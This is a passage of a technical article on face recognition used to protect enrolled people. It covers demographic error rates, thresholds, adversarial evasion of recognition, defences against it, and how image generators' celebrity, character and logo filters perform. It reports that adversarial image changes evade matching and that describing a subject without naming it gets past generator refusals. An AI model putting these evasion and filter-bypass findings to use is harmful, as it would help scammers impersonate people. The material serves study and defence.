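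FPIRᵢ ≈ FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

Here nⱼ is the number of enrolled people in group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group j. False matches between NIST's groups are perhaps 10 to 100 times rarer than false matches within them, so a person's own group usually contributes most of the total. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men. The formula gives an FPIR of 20% for women and 0.8% for men, even though women are a minority of the gallery.

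The mix of people in a gallery can also reverse which group is at a disadvantage. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) found false matches almost four times as likely between women as between men, but men were the disadvantaged group in searches of a mostly male gallery. A mostly male register of barred gamblers could put male customers at the same disadvantage, so a venue can't take its own false alarm rates from NIST's table.

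When enrolled people check their own matches, these differences change how many strangers each person finds in her list. Suppose a platform searches a million faces a day, all of women from the cooking presenter's region, at a threshold that gives Eastern European women one false match in ten million comparisons. An Eastern European presenter would find a stranger in her list about once every ten days. An East Asian presenter, with a false match rate 60 times as high, would find about six a day. She might stop checking, and then the gate would not protect her even when it found a fake of her.

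### Measures of inequality

NIST summarises the differences with two measures, both of which the international standard for such tests requires. The first is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Suppose four groups have false alarm rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 3.2%. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product:

(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 3.2)^¼ = 0.4

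The measure is 3.2 ÷ 0.4 = 8, so the worst-off group's rate is eight times the typical rate. The ordinary average is 0.975 because the worst rate pulls it up, so dividing by it would give only 3.3. With four groups, that ratio can never exceed four.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, here measures how much error rates differ between groups. It is the average gap between two groups' rates, divided by twice the average rate. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. In this example the average gap is 1.58 percentage points, which gives a coefficient of 0.81.

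Neither measure reflects the overall level of error. If all four rates were 100 times lower, the results would still be 8 and 0.81. A developer could also improve both measures by making the software worse for the groups it serves well. If the three lower rates all rose to 0.8%, the first measure would fall from 8 to 2.8, but no group would be better off. A buyer therefore needs the rates themselves, particularly the miss rates if the gate is protective.

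### Why more false alarms can mean fewer misses

Suppose an algorithm gives higher scores to everybody in one group, both when comparing two strangers and when comparing two pictures of one person. If all groups share one threshold, that group gets more false matches, but its enrolled members are also more likely to reach the threshold. The figures below are invented. They assume bell-shaped score distributions and a threshold of 0.40, and groups B and C differ from group A only in their average scores.

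| Group | Average score, two strangers | Average score, same person | False matches per million comparisons | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | 9 | 1.9% |
| B: all scores 0.03 higher | 0.13 | 0.68 | 57 | 1.0% |
| C: as B, but filmed in poor light | 0.13 | 0.62 | 57 | 3.3% |

Group B has six times as many false matches as group A and about half the misses. This makes group B worse off when the system searches for shoplifters, because its innocent members get stopped more often, but better protected than group A when the system searches for deepfakes of enrolled people. Group C has high rates of both errors, and its misses are higher because poor light has lowered its same-person scores.

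The table also shows why false matches usually vary more between groups than misses do. The threshold lies far out in the tail of the strangers' scores, where a small shift in the scores multiplies the number of pairs above it, but closer to the bulk of the same-person scores, where the same shift has a smaller effect.

### Measured misses by group

The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports both error rates by group, so its results can be used to check this reasoning. The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which British police use to search the Police National Database. The probes were photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly taken with phones and ordinary cameras. The gallery contained about 180,000 police custody pictures, balanced by sex and ethnicity.

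Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so there was almost no difference between groups to find. Thresholds produced the differences:

| Group | False alarms at 0.8 | Misses at 0.8 | Misses at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
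| White women | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the three groups with the most false alarms also have the fewest misses, as the reasoning predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because the groups' misses differ by only a few photographs. At 0.9 there were no false alarms, and the pattern holds for Asian volunteers but not for Black volunteers. The software missed 13.1% of photographs of Black people, 8.7% of those of White people and 2.1% of those of Asian people, and all three differences were statistically significant.

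Among the three groups with few false alarms, Black men were missed least often at a threshold of 0.8 but by far the most often at 0.9. About 16% of their correct matches scored between the two thresholds, so a moderate increase in the threshold raised their miss rate far more than any other group's. The laboratory does not give a cause. Lighting is one possibility, since most of the pictures were taken in uncontrolled light.

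The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a loose threshold of 40, the software raised false alerts on 7.0% of walks by Black volunteers and 0.3% of walks by White volunteers. It missed Black volunteers less often, on 2.6% of their walks compared with 5.8% for White volunteers. At 55, a threshold that police have used in some deployments, the differences were no longer significant. Part of the gap in misses may have arisen because more Black volunteers took part on the day when the cameras worked best.

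Whether a higher identification rate is a disadvantage to a group depends on the system's purpose. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its live cameras after a Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people. According to Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026), both this study and the laboratory's found that the software was better at correctly identifying Black men than any other group. That is a reason for people wary of police surveillance to object, but if the same cameras were looking for gamblers who had asked to be stopped, Black men would be the best protected group.

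Essex Police also state that neither study found disproportionate false identifications. The laboratory's results support this claim at a threshold of 55, where there were only seven false alerts to analyse, but not at 50 or below, where the differences were significant.

The third test shows that one group can have the highest rates of both errors, at different thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software that the Home Office has bought to replace Cognitec's. On the same photographs, the Idemia software made no errors at any threshold between 3052 and 3981. Below that range, at 2010, Black women had the highest false-alarm rate, 9.1%, although the difference from other groups was not statistically significant. Above it, at 7727, they had the highest miss rate, 9.8%, compared with 4.7%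 for Black men and 4.0% for White men.

An operator who can keep the match threshold within the error-free range, from 3052 to 3981, has no inequality to correct. But that range came from sharp pictures of only 401 people, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Blurred video would lower the same-person scores and could eliminate the range. A larger gallery would also produce higher scores for strangers. The operator would then have to choose between more false matches and more missed matches, and Black women might have the highest rate of either error.

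### What happened when police raised the threshold

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the database's search software was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the differences, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to council documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

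POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 252,798 searches of this kind in 2024. If the two percentages applied to all of these searches, the higher threshold would have left about 106,000 more of them with no potential match.

The reported figures do not separate correct potential matches from wrong ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, while the police lost three quarters of their potential matches. Most of the matches the police lost may have been wrong, or police photographs may be so much worse than the laboratory's that many correct matches scored low, or both. The Home Office and the council would not disclose the threshold now in use.

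Raising the match threshold can make surveillance fairer by reducing false alarms, but it can also make a protective gate protect groups much less equally, because miss rates may rise more for some groups than for others. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for whichever group has the most false alarms, and the police did roughly that. In the Cognitec test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false alarm, which had affected Black women almost 100 times as often as White women. It also widened the range of miss rates across groups from 0.4–1.4% to 1.0–17.0%.

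The laboratory defines fairness on the assumption that false alerts are generally the greater concern for the people affected, and that a missed match has little effect on the person in the picture. That is reasonable when the person is a suspect but wrong for the cooking presenter, so a supplier's claim that an algorithm passed a fairness test based on this definition is little evidence that it would protect her.

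### Are the differences too small to matter?

The industry replies that good algorithms have nearly eliminated the problem. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, points out that NIST found "undetectable" differences between groups in the most accurate search algorithms, and that an algorithm can have unequal error rates and still be highly accurate for everyone. In Cognitec's defense, the tested version dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company has updated it several times since.

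In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in London produced 2,077 alerts at a strict threshold, and POST reports that 2,067 were correct. The false alarm rate of 0.0003% implies that the cameras scanned about three million faces. Ten false alerts in a year is very few, however unequally they fell across demographic groups. The figures do not include wanted people whom the cameras missed.

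NIST explains that tiny false match rates add up across a large gallery. False alarms also add up across many searches. If a platform searches a million faces from each of two groups, with false alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, it will produce 1,000 false alarms for one group and 3,000 for the other.

A low average error rate can also hide people for whom the system often fails. In the laboratory's live test, the false alert rate at a threshold of 55 was 0.17%, but all seven false alerts came from three of the 401 volunteers, who set off the system on about a quarter of their walks. Misses probably cluster in the same way, since a person whose score is usually close to the threshold will often score below it.

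In good pictures, a gap of half a percentage point between two groups' miss rates would mean 5,000 extra misses in a million appearances. That matters, but the best algorithm in NIST's video test missed 20% of celebrities in news footage, or 200,000 in a million. Most enrolled people are therefore more likely to be missed because of poor footage than because of their demographic group. But an experiment with artificial faces suggests that the gap between groups also grows in poor footage.

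The reply also depends on operators using the best software. British police were still searching with a 2020 version of their software in 2025, and a pub has less money and expertise than the Home Office. NIST's advice is "know your algorithm", because some algorithms have nearly equal error rates across groups and others do not.

### A separate threshold for each group

An operator could instead give each group its own threshold. The laboratory's Cognitec figures show what this might achieve. Suppose the operator wants no group to have false alarms in more than 0.5% of searches and picks the loosest threshold in the laboratory's table that meets this target.

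| Group | Own threshold | False alarms | Misses | Misses if everybody had 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.85 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 0.90 | 0.0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.80 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.80 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Every group except Black women has fewer misses with its own threshold. Black women's miss rate stays at 9.9% because the shared threshold was already raised to 0.9 on their account. The laboratory reported thresholds in steps of 0.05, and one between 0.85 and 0.90 would probably suit them better. Black men gain the most, and a single threshold for all Black people would have hidden the difference between Black men and Black women.

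The operator could instead equalise misses by lowering the threshold for groups whose enrolled members score low. That suits a protective gate better, but strangers who resemble those members would then set off more false alarms. Changing a group's threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so only a better algorithm or better pictures can help a group that has higher rates of both, as Black women did with the Idemia software outside its error-free range.

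Adjusting a system for demographic groups also raises practical problems. NIST notes that a system usually has no way to adjust itself to the person in the picture. It would first have to guess the person's sex and ethnicity, which adds a classifier that can make mistakes. It would do this for every customer or bystander, few of whom agreed to it. Some people also don't fit the groups used. For example, 24 of the laboratory's 401 volunteers fell under "mixed and other" and had no category in its results. A rule that sets a different standard of proof by race also invites a legal challenge, even if it is meant to make outcomes more equal.

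The operator of a protective gate can avoid some of these objections because it already knows whom it is looking for. It could set a threshold for each enrolled person instead of basing the threshold on the person in the picture. The operator would compare each new template with a large, varied set of strangers' faces and set the threshold so that the same small share of them match for every enrolled person. Since false matches come mostly from a person's own demographic group, this would correct for much of the difference between groups without labelling anyone by race or sex.

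People with many lookalikes would get stricter thresholds and therefore more misses, which is the wrong result if the aim is to protect them. Where people review their own matches, as on YouTube, the operator could let them choose the threshold. The presenter with six strangers a day in her list might prefer a stricter one, or she might accept the strangers while a scam that uses her face is spreading.

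## Deliberate evasion of recognition

Some people want a gate to fail to recognise a face. The scammer hopes that YouTube's software will not match his fake to the cooking presenter, and a few barred gamblers pull their hats down at the door. Grother distinguishes such attacks by their effect on the similarity score. Impersonation raises the score so that the system mistakes the attacker for someone else, while evasion lowers it so that a search does not return the person's earlier enrolment.

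A protective gate acts against the attacker when it finds a match, so he gains by not matching. Impersonation is the main worry for a phone or a bank, where a match lets him in. It can still do harm with a protective gate, for example if somebody fills the presenter's list with videos made to match her template, but she would at least see them.

Someone making a deepfake of a presenter wants viewers to recognise her but software not to, which limits how far he can change her face. A gambler wants neither the camera nor the staff to recognise him, so he can cover as much of his face as the staff will tolerate.

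### Why evasion is easier than impersonation

Someone evading a gate only has to score below its threshold, whereas an impersonator has to match a particular person. If the threshold is 0.40, a score of 0.39 works as well for evasion as 0.05. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) note in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* that making a model identify a face as a chosen person is more complicated than making it identify the face as anybody else.

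Attackers can also try again. If a gate catches 90% of altered videos and each attempt is independent, a scammer who uploads ten versions has a 65% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the gate catches 99%, the chance is 10% with ten versions and 63% with a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because a platform can close the scammer's account and staff may remember a gambler's face. But the scammer also learns which versions failed when the platform removes them. Tests that report success per image don't account for repeated attempts.

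A scammer who wants a trusted face can often use a doctor who has never enrolled instead of a presenter who has. Even a gate that recognised every enrolled person might therefore lead some scammers to impersonate other people, and a fall in fakes of enrolled people would overstate the fall in scams. Gamblers can similarly avoid recognition by going to a pub without cameras, and users of image generators can describe a celebrity without naming them.

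### Attacks in front of a camera

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, reviewed 40 papers published since 2016 on using accessories, stickers or light to change what the camera sees. They cite 26 papers for laboratory tests and only four for tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. Most of the work targets older recognition models.

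Evading recognition is harder outside the laboratory because an attack has to keep working as the wearer turns, moves and passes under different lights, and after the camera processes the image. According to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), attacks designed without accounting for that processing are much less successful in realistic conditions. Many attacks also look strange, which may matter more at a staffed door than whether they fool the software. A cap and sunglasses attract less attention, but the best software now recognises many people in sunglasses.

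Nobody knows how common deliberate evasion is. Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks* reports that there is no unified system for recording attacks on biometric systems, and that police forces code them differently. A successful evasion also produces a missed match, so the operator's records look the same as if the camera had been badly placed.

### Altered images

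The scammer works with files, so he can change pixels directly. Researchers have shown since the 2010s that changes too small for people to notice can greatly alter a face's template. Reported success rates are often above 90%, but they depend heavily on the test.

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined how the developers of 13 methods for altering portraits to evade face recognition had tested them. Most had given the recognition model a shrunken copy of the whole photograph or of a rough box around the face, whereas real systems align and crop the face first. The researchers therefore scored the same 1,000 altered portraits both ways, counting an evasion as successful when the altered portrait no longer matched the original.

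| How the software received the portrait | Standard attack succeeded | Stronger attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph, shrunk | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Face detected, aligned and cropped | 24.4% | 86.0% |

The standard attack lost more than half of its success, while the stronger attack, which the same researchers had designed earlier, lost little. On three newer recognition models, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its success under realistic processing, so it worked on at most one portrait in ten. The stronger attack lost between 20% and 69%. The usual whole-photograph test can also understate an attack's success. The only one of the 13 methods whose developers had aligned the faces did 25 percentage points better under realistic processing than in that test.

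An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the target system. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the model, which YouTube and Meta do not give to outsiders. In a black-box test, the attacker prepares the image on other models and hopes that the effect transfers. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, used 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities to test an intermediate case, in which the attacker knew the recognition model but not the software that finds the face. When the attacker and the target system used the same face detector, nearly every attack succeeded. With different detectors, success fell as low as 22%, although it stayed above 95% for some pairs.

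An operator should not count on a different face detector for protection, because Croft and colleagues left alignment out of their test. When Parlayıcı and colleagues changed the detector in a system that aligned faces, the success rate of evasion changed by less than two percentage points. Alignment puts the face in nearly the same position whichever detector found it.

Compression on upload does not reliably protect against these attacks either. Wei and colleagues list it among the steps that can weaken an attack filmed by a camera, and it may also damage small pixel changes in a file. But Parlayıcı and colleagues tested attacks designed to withstand realistic processing, and they still worked after several levels of JPEG compression.

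These tests also make evasion look harder than it would be at a real gate. The main results of Parlayıcı and colleagues use a threshold that allows one false match in 100 comparisons. A gate with thousands of people enrolled needs a far stricter threshold, so a smaller change to the image is enough to push the match score below it.

The table also compares each altered portrait with the same portrait before alteration, which would otherwise get a perfect score. A gate compares it with different photographs of the person, whose scores start lower. In a test against other photographs of 142 celebrities, the stronger attack succeeded about 96% of the time under realistic processing, compared with about 89% against the original picture. (Part of the rise probably comes from the stricter threshold needed when there are several photographs to match.)

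Published rates for impersonation and evasion are hard to compare because the thresholds are unreliable. Ten of the 13 methods use the same four thresholds, which have circulated since 2021, and none of the papers explains where they came from. Developers meant them to allow 1% false matches, but on whole photographs they allow 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and evasion look harder. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold, their measured success rates for two published impersonation methods fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. Neither the 90% figures nor the lower ones can be used as a gate's miss rate, because they apply only to deliberately altered images.

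### What defences achieve

Developers can train a recognition model on altered images so that it learns to ignore the changes. Kilany and Mahfouz report that this protects against the attacks used in training but not others, and that it slows training. This training can also reduce accuracy, as Dai and colleagues found when they retrained ArcFace on pictures with makeup.

Another option is to clean images before comparing them. Cleaning every image also changes those that haven't been tampered with, which can stop genuine pairs from matching. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, some developers therefore clean only images that a detector has flagged, which makes the defence depend on the detector.

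Several recognition models together are harder to evade than one, because an image designed to fool one may not fool the others. But if a match on any of four models is enough, the false match rate can be up to four times that of a single model. The operator then has to raise each model's threshold to reduce false matches, which loses some of the benefit. The benefit is also smaller if the models are similar, because an attack on one is more likely to work on the others.

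A platform also has the advantage of keeping the file, so it can search old uploads again with newer software. This could expose fakes that passed the first time, because the standard attack worked on at most a tenth of portraits when newer models processed them realistically. YouTube, however, searches each video only once.

The best figures on false alarms come from a NIST test of software that looks for signs of an attack without identifying the person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) covers 82 algorithms submitted by 45 developers; 27 of the algorithms attempted to detect evasion. NIST tested them on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of ordinary faces. It kept some attack types secret, naming only those that several developers could detect well. The table gives the best result for each type, often from different algorithms.

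| Type of evasion | Attacks missed when 1% of ordinary faces set off an alarm | Ordinary faces that set off an alarm when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | 0% |
| Printed photo or tablet screen | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges out of view | 6% | 5.2% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 1.4% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 13% | 15.1% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 19.1% |

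At the 1% setting, a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would have about 100 false alarms daily and could still miss most attacks of type 4. To miss only 1% of those attacks, it would have to stop about 1,900 ordinary visitors a day. The test was also easier than a casino entrance because its subjects cooperated and stood in the middle of the picture. Ngan and colleagues also combined four of the more accurate attack detectors, which together beat the best single detector for most types of evasion. This result does not show how well four face matchers would work together.

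Detectors were generally better at spotting impersonation than evasion, even when NIST showed them the same attacks. For type 4 attacks, the best detector missed 13% when looking for impersonation and 62% when looking for evasion. Developers may have put more work into impersonation because that is what banks and phone makers worry about. A casino that buys a detector based on its impersonation score could find that it misses more evasion attempts than expected.

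An alarm also does not identify the person behind the mask. Staff can ask a customer to uncover their face or show an ID, but a platform can only send the image for closer review, and it would receive many images that people had retouched with no intent to evade recognition.

NIST's test did not cover digitally altered images, and detectors for those have trouble with unfamiliar methods. Grother describes this problem for morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces. Software that examines a single picture can work well on morphs from a generator it saw in training, but not on those from other generators. Comparing the suspect picture with a trusted live photograph generalises better. At a border, a camera takes that photograph of the traveller. YouTube holds the presenter's selfie video, but it would need to know that an uploaded video shows her before it could pick her selfie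 for the comparison.

### Tools that hide people from recognition

Many people who want to avoid recognition have done nothing wrong. *Fawkes* (2020) describes a tool for people who object to companies and governments scanning faces without consent. It makes small changes to their photographs before they are posted, so that a recognition model trained on the pictures learns a misleading version of the face. In its developers' tests, the tool protected people at least 95% of the time, and every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. A year later, there were enough similar tools for *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) to compare them systematically.

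Such protection may not last, because a person cannot recall photographs that others have already copied, and a better model may later recognise the face in them. Some other tools alter a photograph so that it matches a chosen person other than the one it shows. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) warns that the altered photograph may still score high against the person it shows, who could then appear as the second-best match.

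Privacy tools alter a picture so that people still recognise the person but software does not, which is also what a scammer needs to get past a protective gate. The more often such a tool succeeds, the more often the gate fails. If a scammer copied one of the altered portraits in the test by Parlayıcı and colleagues directly into an ad, a gate with the same software and threshold would miss it between 24% and 86% of the time, depending on the method.

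The tools can also make enrolment less reliable. Meta computes its templates from public figures' own photographs. If a politician has altered her photographs to avoid recognition, her template may no longer describe her face, and an ad that uses ordinary television footage of her may not match it. YouTube is less vulnerable because it asks for a selfie video, though it also uses the person's uploads.

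Newer tools try to disrupt the fakes themselves. One, by Xiong and colleagues, alters a photograph so that image generators cannot reproduce the person in it. If this works completely, the fake no longer looks like the person and she needs no gate, but if it works only partly, the fake might still convince viewers while scoring too low for the gate to catch. The researchers did not test a gate on the fakes that people still recognised, though they report that human judges also found the identity protected.

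Better defences would harm the people who rely on these tools. A model that recognises people despite altered pixels will find more fakes of the presenter, and will also identify a protester who altered his photographs to avoid being found in a police search. An operator could use such a model only to recognise enrolled people, but anyone building a recognition system could use the same method.

A simple way to resolve part of the conflict is to let people enrol privately with an unaltered photograph while they post altered ones. This suits a presenter who trusts YouTube but nobody else, though it does not help someone who uses the tool to keep their face from YouTube itself.

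None of these studies measures how often a gate fails to protect enrolled people because they have altered their own photographs. The success rates above are for altered pictures reposted without further changes, not for altered enrolment photographs or fakes made from altered pictures. An operator could measure this by enrolling volunteers with and without altered photographs, making fakes from both sets, and counting how many of the fakes the gate catches and how many of them viewers still recognise.

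## Image generators that protect known people, characters and logos

A company that runs an image generator can refuse to make a fake of the cooking presenter, whereas a video platform can look for one only after somebody has made it. Most generators have no gallery of people who asked for this protection. Their filters recognise people, characters and logos that a developer listed, or that appeared often enough in training data for a classifier to learn them. Protection therefore depends on fame, and a person who becomes famous after the developers built the filter may go unrecognised for a while.

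### Where a generator can check a request

The simplest gate refuses any request that contains a name on a list. It misses people whom the user describes without naming, and it can't tell apart people who share a name. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Michael Jordan, the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. Ordinary names can cause problems too. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer who posts as mkcoder asked a Google model for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face" and received the error code that Google lists for its celebrity filter.

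A classifier that reads the whole prompt can catch more than a list can, because it can learn that "the actor who played James Bond in *Skyfall*" means Daniel Craig. A classifier that examines the finished picture doesn't depend on the wording, but it has to recognise a generated face, which is difficult. If the user uploads a photograph to edit, the company can check that as well.

Using several gates helps when they fail on different requests. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that 3,112 prompts designed to break the company's rules produced 685 forbidden images. The image check caught 87.3% of these images and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they missed 3.9%, close to the 2.9% expected if the two checks failed independently. These figures cover all the rules, including those on violence and sexual content, so they don't show how often the checks recognise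 a person.

Extra gates also block legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests in which adding refusals by the chat model to the other checks cut forbidden results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI used to try to stop its DALL·E models from making any picture of a public figure. In March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, it stopped blocking adult public figures and let them opt out instead. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and any picture that broke its other rules, such as those on erotic or hateful content.

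OpenAI's head of model behaviour defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), arguing that the company should not decide who is "important enough" for protection. Anyone the models can depict could instead decide for themselves. The addendum adds that a ban on public figures blocks satire and teaching material. This is a fair point, since political cartoonists need to draw politicians.

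But an opt-out list is a form of enrolment, and it protects only people who know about it. The presenter would also have to find out that a model can draw her. She could test this by typing in her name, but she would have to think of doing so, and repeat it with every company's generator and perhaps every new version.

OpenAI's video app Sora launched in September 2025 with tighter limits, including a restriction on uploading images that showed a photorealistic person. Users could still make fake videos of dead people. Biometric Update describes one of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store. After such videos spread, OpenAI and King's estate announced stronger protection, and OpenAI said other estates could also ask it to block a likeness. According to Fortune (2025), it was unclear how OpenAI would decide who counts as a historical figure, or whether families would have to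 apply case by case. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI also saw "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures.

Google blocks pictures of famous people by default. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists a filter for photorealistic pictures of celebrities, which checks both the prompt and the finished image, and another for "third-party content". A similar page for the Gemini image models also lists the celebrity filter. Neither page defines a celebrity or lists a filter against depicting specific private adults. Google Cloud lets approved projects depict prominent people with its video model, Veo.

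A celebrity filter checks who is in a picture but cannot check whether that person agreed to its use. Xerost's *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter* describes a service that could not upload photographs of an artist, although the developer says the artist had signed a licence for AI videos.

### Sony AI's test of 14 generators

The most detailed public test of these gates comes from Sony AI, part of a group that owns film studios and game characters and so has an interest in the results. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) used nine prompts for each of 201 subjects, 1,809 in all. The subjects fell into five categories: celebrities, superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video game characters, and company logos. Three prompts named the subject, and two of those also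 described it. The other six described the subject without naming it, either in sentences or as keywords.

In March 2026 the researchers ran every prompt on 14 generators and requested two images unless the generator refused. They counted refusals from the services' error codes and used a separate model, Qwen3-VL, to check whether each image contained a recognisable celebrity, character or logo.

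| Generator | Developer | Refused | Recognisable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 | Amazon | 50% | 17% |
| Nova Canvas | Amazon | 37% | 14% |
| Gen-4 Image | Runway | 31% | 19% |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 16% | 40% |
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI | 11% | 18% |
| Nano Banana | Google | 11% | 45% |
| Imagen 3 | Google | 6% | 44% |
| Imagen 4 | Google | 5% | 49% |
| Stable Image Core 1 | Stability AI | 1% | 42% |
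| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI | 1% | 41% |
| Stable Image Ultra 1 | Stability AI | 1% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | Stability AI | 0% | 44% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | PixArt-alpha | 0% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | Black Forest Labs | 0% | 34% |

The three open models, which anyone can download and run, refused no requests. A scammer refused by Amazon's generator can switch to one of them, so a strict gate at one company protects the presenter only from people who don't try another generator.

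DALL·E 3 refused few prompts but also gave few recognisable results. OpenAI has said that it rewrites DALL·E 3 prompts partly to protect intellectual property, which may be why few results were recognisable. A count of refusals would miss this kind of protection, as well as cases where a model draws the subject badly.

Amazon's two models and Runway's refused about 80% of prompts that named the subject, and nearly all of them outside the logo category. Adding a description to the name didn't get more prompts past the gates, but leaving the name out did. On average, the 14 generators refused only 7% to 8% of prompts without the name. Prompts without the name gave a recognisable result 27% to 28% of the time, compared with about 50% for prompts with it.

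The average combines very different results for real and fictional people. Descriptions of superheroes gave a recognisable result 47% to 48% of the time, and descriptions of celebrities only 7% to 8%. A golden lasso and a tiara point to Wonder Woman, but short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw fit many men besides Daniel Craig. Hoag and colleagues add that some developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. Whatever the reason, a description in words works poorly for faking a real person, and much less well than a photograph.

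**Logos.** The three strictest generators refused only 1% to 2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30% to 70% of prompts in the other categories. DALL·E 3 refused logo prompts more often than prompts in any other category, at 24%. Weak logo protection matters for scams because an advertisement that pairs a presenter's face with a bank's logo is more convincing than one with the face alone.

Google documents a celebrity filter, but in testing, Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused more than 5% of prompts in only one category, superheroes and villains. The filter covers photorealistic pictures, and the test prompts that named a subject asked for "a depiction", which may explain some of the gap.

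The generators refused requests for better-known subjects 1.2 times as often as requests for less-known ones, and reproduced the better-known subjects 1.7 times as often. Average rates of refusal and of recognisable results were about the same for subjects from Eastern and Western countries.

### How much the detector's mistakes matter

Hoag and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on 14,809 images, of which 6,885 showed the subject and 7,924 did not. It classified only 67.7% of them correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 71.3%. These numbers imply that it detected about 86% of the images that showed the subject and wrongly flagged about 48% of the rest.

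If the detector had raised false alarms in the main test as often as it did on the human-labelled test images, a generator that never reproduced anybody would still have scored about 48%. Most of the generators scored lower than that even with refused prompts excluded, so the detector must have raised fewer false alarms on their pictures. One reason may be that people labelled the test images by whether they showed a particular subject, while the detector looked for any celebrity, character or logo. If a search for one superhero returned a picture of another, flagging that picture would count as a false alarm.

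The recognisable-result column is therefore uncertain and probably too high. A difference of a few points between two generators is not meaningful, but the gap between Amazon's 14% and Google's 49% is too large to dismiss, since the same detector was used for both. The ratio of 1.7 for popular subjects is probably exaggerated, because the detector recognises famous faces and characters better.

Refusals don't depend on the detector, but the error codes give "content moderation" as the reason and don't identify the rule that applied. For Nano Banana, the researchers had to count a code that meant only "unknown". Their prompts also labelled each named subject, for example as a "real-life celebrity", which may have triggered gates that an ordinary request would pass.

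Some of the models are no longer available. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, said all Imagen models would shut down on 17 August 2026. OpenAI has released newer generators than the two in the table.

### When a model knows a face and when it invents one

An image generator can reproduce a person from a name only if it has learned which face goes with that name. Otherwise it makes up a plausible face from whatever the name suggests about sex, age and origin. Alper and colleagues built a test to tell these cases apart, using 1,269 people with English Wikipedia entries, ranging from world-famous to obscure. For each person, they also made up a similar name that probably belongs to nobody famous, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster.

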